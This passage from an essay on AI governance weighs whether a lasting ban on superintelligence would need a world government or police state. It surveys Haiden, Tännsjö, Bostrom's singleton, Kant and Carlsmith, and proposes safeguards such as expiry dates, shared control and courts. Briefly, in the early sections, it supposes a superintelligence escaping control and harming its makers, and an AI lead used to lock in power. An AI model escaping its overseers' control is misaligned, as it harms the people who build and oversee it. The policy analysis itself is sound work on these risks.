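Michael Haiden (2022), in *Regulating Human Enhancement Technologies*, applies the argument to technologies that make healthy people stronger or cleverer. He imagines two hostile countries that could each alter their soldiers to feel no empathy or disgust. A group of ethicists in each country promises the other group that it will stop its own government from doing this. Even if both groups are sincere, neither can know whether the other will succeed, and if only one does, its country's ordinary soldiers will face the other country's altered ones.

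Haiden considers three alternatives to a world state and rejects them all. International institutions can punish cheats by denying them future cooperation, but the gains from enhancement may outweigh that loss, and the leading countries may never join. Democracies rarely fight each other, but they still compete, as the United States and Japan did while allied. Norms fail under pressure: American officers considered using nuclear weapons in Korea although a taboo against them was emerging. That leaves a world state, which Haiden wants to grow out of solidarity across borders rather than conquest.

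Haiden's argument hardly applies to reproductive cloning, which gives a state no edge worth competing for. It applies much better to superintelligence. He thinks the world has survived nuclear weapons without a world state because a country that uses them expects retaliation, whereas nobody retaliates against a neighbour for having cleverer workers. Unlike cleverer workers, a superintelligence that escaped control would harm its own makers too, so a government that believes in the danger has a selfish reason to hold back, as in the two-state game. His case for a world state is therefore strongest where governments don't believe in the danger.

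The argument has also failed before. In 1958 Bertrand Russell wrote that only a world government with a monopoly of serious weapons could permanently prevent great wars. There has been no nuclear war since, even though no world government was formed. The world may have been lucky, but Russell's prediction is a reason to doubt the claim that competition leaves no alternative to world government.

### Despotism first, democracy later

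The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö sees the same problem in climate change. Each country does best if the others cut emissions and it doesn't, and voters reward politicians who bargain for that. He therefore proposed a global democracy, with an elected world parliament and a government that answers to it. He hoped to add an elected assembly to the United Nations while countries with safe borders gradually gave up their defences in return for guarantees. He now calls that plan "overly naïve" because it might take centuries.

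In *Global Democracy and the Resort to Despotism*, Tännsjö (2019) puts world government before global democracy. As a last resort, the members of the UN Security Council would seize power and form a "proto-world government". It would deal only with global warming, enforce its decisions with sanctions and the armies of its strongest members, and allow no state to leave. Tännsjö says national democracies could survive under it, though they would lose their sovereignty. He expects this government to be unstable and to offer elections to gain legitimacy.

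For superintelligence, the plan assumes most of what it is supposed to achieve. The five permanent members would have to allow the takeover, and if they agreed to that, they could agree to stop building superintelligence instead. Tännsjö can reply that states can break an agreement at any time but could not leave a world state. But his proto-government would have no forces of its own at first, so the United States or China could still leave.

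The step to democracy is just as doubtful. Tännsjö acknowledges that any permanent member could block a new UN Charter, since all of them would have to ratify it. He also notes that revolutions need few active supporters, citing a survey in which only 8% of Egyptians and 16% of Tunisians had joined the Arab Spring protests. But Egypt's army removed the elected president in 2013, and Tunisia's president suspended parliament in 2021.

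### Why a singleton need not be a government

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with one power at the top, which must be able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory, including taxation. This category is broader than world government. A world republic or dictatorship could be a singleton, and so could a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and otherwise left people alone.

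A singleton might not have a central office. If all advanced societies came to share the same basic values, Bostrom would count those values and the people who hold them as a single agency. A moral code could also spread by being self-enforcing. If it requires followers to favour one another, outsiders gain by joining once enough people have done so.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues uses a little of this logic by letting parties sell AI chips to each other but not to outsiders. The agreement wouldn't create a singleton, because it wouldn't control taxes or most other things governments do. Bostrom's examples show that states could in theory coordinate without a world government, but they don't show that shared values or a self-enforcing code would appear in time.

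### Bodies with authority over one subject

Countries have already given real authority to bodies with narrow tasks without accepting a world government. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, a two-thirds majority can speed up the phase-out of a chemical the treaty already covers, and the decision binds even the parties that voted against it. Parties also restrict trade in these chemicals with countries that haven't joined. Nearly every country has joined.

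Haiden replies that countries would probably have used less of the most harmful chemicals anyway, because replacements were already available. He is right that the replacements made the treaty easier to keep. A cloning treaty would also be easy to keep, because states would give up very little. But a state that stopped work on superintelligence might be giving up the most valuable technology in history, and the protocol is not evidence that states would accept majority decisions about that technology.

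The European Union is a harder case for Haiden. Its court can fine a member government, although the Union has no army to collect the money. Governments usually comply because they value membership more than winning one dispute. Haiden objects that the Union still competes with countries outside it, but this doesn't show that a global body would need an army to be obeyed.

Several theorists look for something between today's system and a world state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006), Thomas Pogge would give central bodies the final word on some subjects and states the final word on others. Alexander Wendt thinks a world state could keep national armies and have no single leader. Daniel Deudney would have states restrain each other without any ruler above them.

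Jebari and Adler (2025) argue in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* that anything from a voluntary union to a centralised world state would reduce the danger from AI, because states would trust each other more and race less. They also report Wendt's guess that a world state will emerge within about 200 years, far too late if superintelligence arrives soon. Unlike a voluntary union, though, a world state could stop a great power that had decided to go ahead.

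A treaty can therefore hold without a common power as long as the strongest states want to keep it, and they can enforce it on most others. But if it must hold even after the United States or China changes its mind, it needs an enforcer with powers that no international body has ever had.

### A tyranny with no outside

Immanuel Kant warned in 1795 against merging all states under one ruler. In the *First Supplement of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, he writes that "laws always lose in vigor what government gains in extent". He expected a universal monarchy to become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. Tännsjö answers that a world government could avoid the subjects on which distant laws work badly. This addresses Kant's fear that such a government would be too weak to last, but not his fear that it would be oppressive.

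Later critics developed both fears. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought a world government would pursue its own interests at the expense of states, and that the prospect of one would invite a world civil war. John Rawls followed Kant in predicting that a world government would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire full of rebellions.

Koenig-Archibugi complains that some leading theorists dismissed a world state simply by citing Kant. He used data on most countries over 120 years to build statistical models of how long democracies last, given conditions such as their wealth and culture. He then simulated a single country with the characteristics of the whole world, and concludes that a democratic world state could survive. This is better evidence than a 1795 quotation from Kant, but it comes entirely from countries that existed alongside others, as a world state would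 not.

Bostrom points out that when one state ruins its economy or oppresses its people, others may overtake it or intervene, its citizens may emigrate, and reformers can point to something better abroad. The subjects of a bad singleton would have none of these remedies, and it might use surveillance to stay in power permanently. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* similarly argues that people could no longer "vote with their feet". Haiden, who wants a world state, concedes that there would be nowhere to flee and no Allies to defeat it.

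### Would a lasting AI ban need a police state?

Some opponents of a long AI pause expect it to lead to this kind of tyranny. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* quotes two of them. Nora Belrose fears that the global government needed to enforce a ban would "greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny", and Matthew Barnett thinks an indefinite pause would fail in the long run without a worldwide police state. The worry is that better algorithms will eventually let people build dangerous AI on a personal computer, which a government could prevent only by watching everybody.

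AI Impacts argues that ordinary laws could hold back AI without drastic upheaval, as regulation held back American nuclear power. Someone who learned in 1978 that no American nuclear plant begun after that year would open until 2023 might have predicted a nuclear war, an economic collapse or an Orwellian state. Instead, a regulator made new plants too expensive to build. On this view, laws restricting AI would be more effective because algorithms would improve more slowly once money and talent had moved elsewhere.

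The example shows that a rich country can give up much of a valuable technology without becoming a dictatorship. But AI Impacts admits that most of its evidence covers only about fifty years, and some of those bans were violated. The Soviet Union joined the treaty against biological weapons and then secretly kept developing them. Jebari and Adler report that its programme could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox, and it accidentally released anthrax in 1979. The world might not survive a similar violation of a ban on superintelligence.

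*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a ban on superintelligence. A page on the book's website, *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, replies differently, arguing that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, so one more ban would hardly change their power. It adds that the ban need not intrude on ordinary people if it starts now, while the most advanced AI still requires enormous numbers of specialised chips. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, also wants governments to act soon, because they may lose the ability to restrain AI without noticing.

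This argument is convincing about domestic law but less so about international enforcement, since few governments are used to foreign inspectors approving computer programs on their territory. Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, expects enforcement to be more intrusive than existing arms control because the rewards for breaking the rule would be large. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself.

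The amount of surveillance a ban needs depends mainly on how long it must last. Better algorithms gradually weaken limits on chips, but Carlsmith thinks those limits alone could hold for at least a few years. To be highly confident that nobody anywhere was secretly improving algorithms, governments would need a surveillance system he calls extremely scary.

The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) objects that nobody could enforce a pause on large states that refused, and that an effective pause would require systematic surveillance of computing worldwide. This is a strong objection to a ban that must last for decades, but a pause of a few years that the great powers wanted to keep could probably work with less surveillance.

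A ban on cloning raises no such worry, because ordinary clinic inspections would be enough to enforce it.

### Power without a ban

Leaving superintelligence unregulated could also produce a tyranny. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists authoritarian lock-in, a dictatorship that nobody can remove, among the risks of the present path. Bostrom thinks a state or company with a decisive lead in AI could use it to stop anyone else from catching up. The world would then be under a single power (a "singleton") anyway, and one that people set up in advance might share the benefits more fairly.

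A ban could reduce this danger if the authority enforcing it could not build superintelligence itself. American aviation regulators can ground a plane without owning an airline, and inspectors could likewise switch off a data centre without running one. Their power would be dangerous, but much smaller than that of a government with an obedient superintelligence.

Carlsmith warns that this separation is difficult between rival states, because they have no neutral inspector. To approve a new American system as safe, an international body would need to see how it worked, and its Chinese staff might pass what they learned to a secret project at home. Governments could avoid the problem by putting all advanced AI into one joint project, or by letting one country become strong enough to impose the rules, but either would concentrate power again. Carlsmith is unsure whether restraint would concentrate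 power more or less than unrestrained development, and thinks the answer depends on the form of restraint.

### Comparing the two dangers

| | Uncontrolled superintelligence | Tyranny by an enforcement authority |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Experts often say 5% to 25% | Unknown, but higher if its powers are broad or permanent |
| Severity | Possibly everyone's death | Oppression with nowhere to flee |
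| Reversibility | None after extinction | Possible, unless surveillance makes revolt hopeless |
| Main evidence | Expert judgement and failures of weaker systems | Abuse of power by national governments |

The claim that governments abuse power has the best support here, because history is full of examples. It is also well established that states sometimes cheat on treaties and that some technologies stay restricted for decades. The probabilities for superintelligence are mostly informed guesses. The idea of a permanent tyranny is too, since every past dictatorship had other countries outside its control. AI Impacts doubts that even a police state could last a thousand years unless each generation persuaded the next that it was worth keeping.

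Extinction is worse than tyranny because nobody would be left to recover from it, but that doesn't justify every measure to prevent extinction. Suppose a ban would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%, and someone thinks extinction is twice as bad as a lasting world tyranny. That person should support the ban unless it adds more than ten percentage points to the risk of tyranny. If the ban would cut the extinction risk only from 1% to 0.5%, the limit falls to one point, and a powerful new authority could easily add more risk than that.

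A ban on cloning would not prevent any catastrophe serious enough to justify even a small risk of world tyranny. If states ever created a strong enforcement authority for superintelligence, they would have no reason to let it police cloning at fertility clinics as well.

### Safeguards and what they cost

Limiting the authority to a single subject protects people without weakening enforcement much. Tännsjö thinks his proto-government would soon fall into disrepute if it went beyond global warming. National governments would continue to make nearly all other laws, so a dissident or a persecuted believer could still move to a country with different laws, which a world state would make impossible. The limit is harder to keep for AI than for cloning, because hospitals, banks and armies all use computers. A treaty could help by giving inspectors power only over large groups of AI chips and forbidding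 them to use what they learned for anything else.

**Expiry dates**, which Carlsmith suggests, would stop emergency powers from becoming permanent by default. But if the whole ban on superintelligence expired on a known date, a state could stockpile chips and wait. The ban would also end if one great power refused to renew it. A safer design would let the inspectors' most intrusive powers lapse after a few years unless states renewed them, but keep the ban in force until states voted to lift it.

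**Shared control** would prevent one government from taking over the authority. Deudney wants several separate authorities to have to agree before anyone can use weapons of mass destruction. A similar rule would suit decisions to attack a data centre or to permit superintelligence, because a mistake in either could be disastrous. If inspections also needed unanimous approval, a state with something to hide could block them, so any one of several independent bodies could have the power to order an inspection. An attack would need the approval of them all, although a single body could then prevent one that was necessary.

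Courts could stop an inspector from searching a journalist's computer on the pretext of looking for AI research, and could award compensation for a needless shutdown. They would slow enforcement only if inspectors needed a ruling before every visit. Judges could instead review ordinary inspections afterwards and require advance approval only for searches of private homes. Courts would do less to restrain the great powers, which could ignore a judgment as they can ignore the treaty.

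A **right of exit** is the best protection for a state that thinks the authority has become oppressive, but it is also the protection that most weakens enforcement. The European Union allows withdrawal, and Britain left in 2020. If a country could leave an AI agreement as freely, it could stay until it was ready to build superintelligence and then leave. The withdrawal terms in the draft by Scher and colleagues prevent this, but they are so strict that they hardly amount to a right of exit. Tännsjö would abolish the right. A cloning treaty, by contrast, could safely let any member leave on a year's notice.
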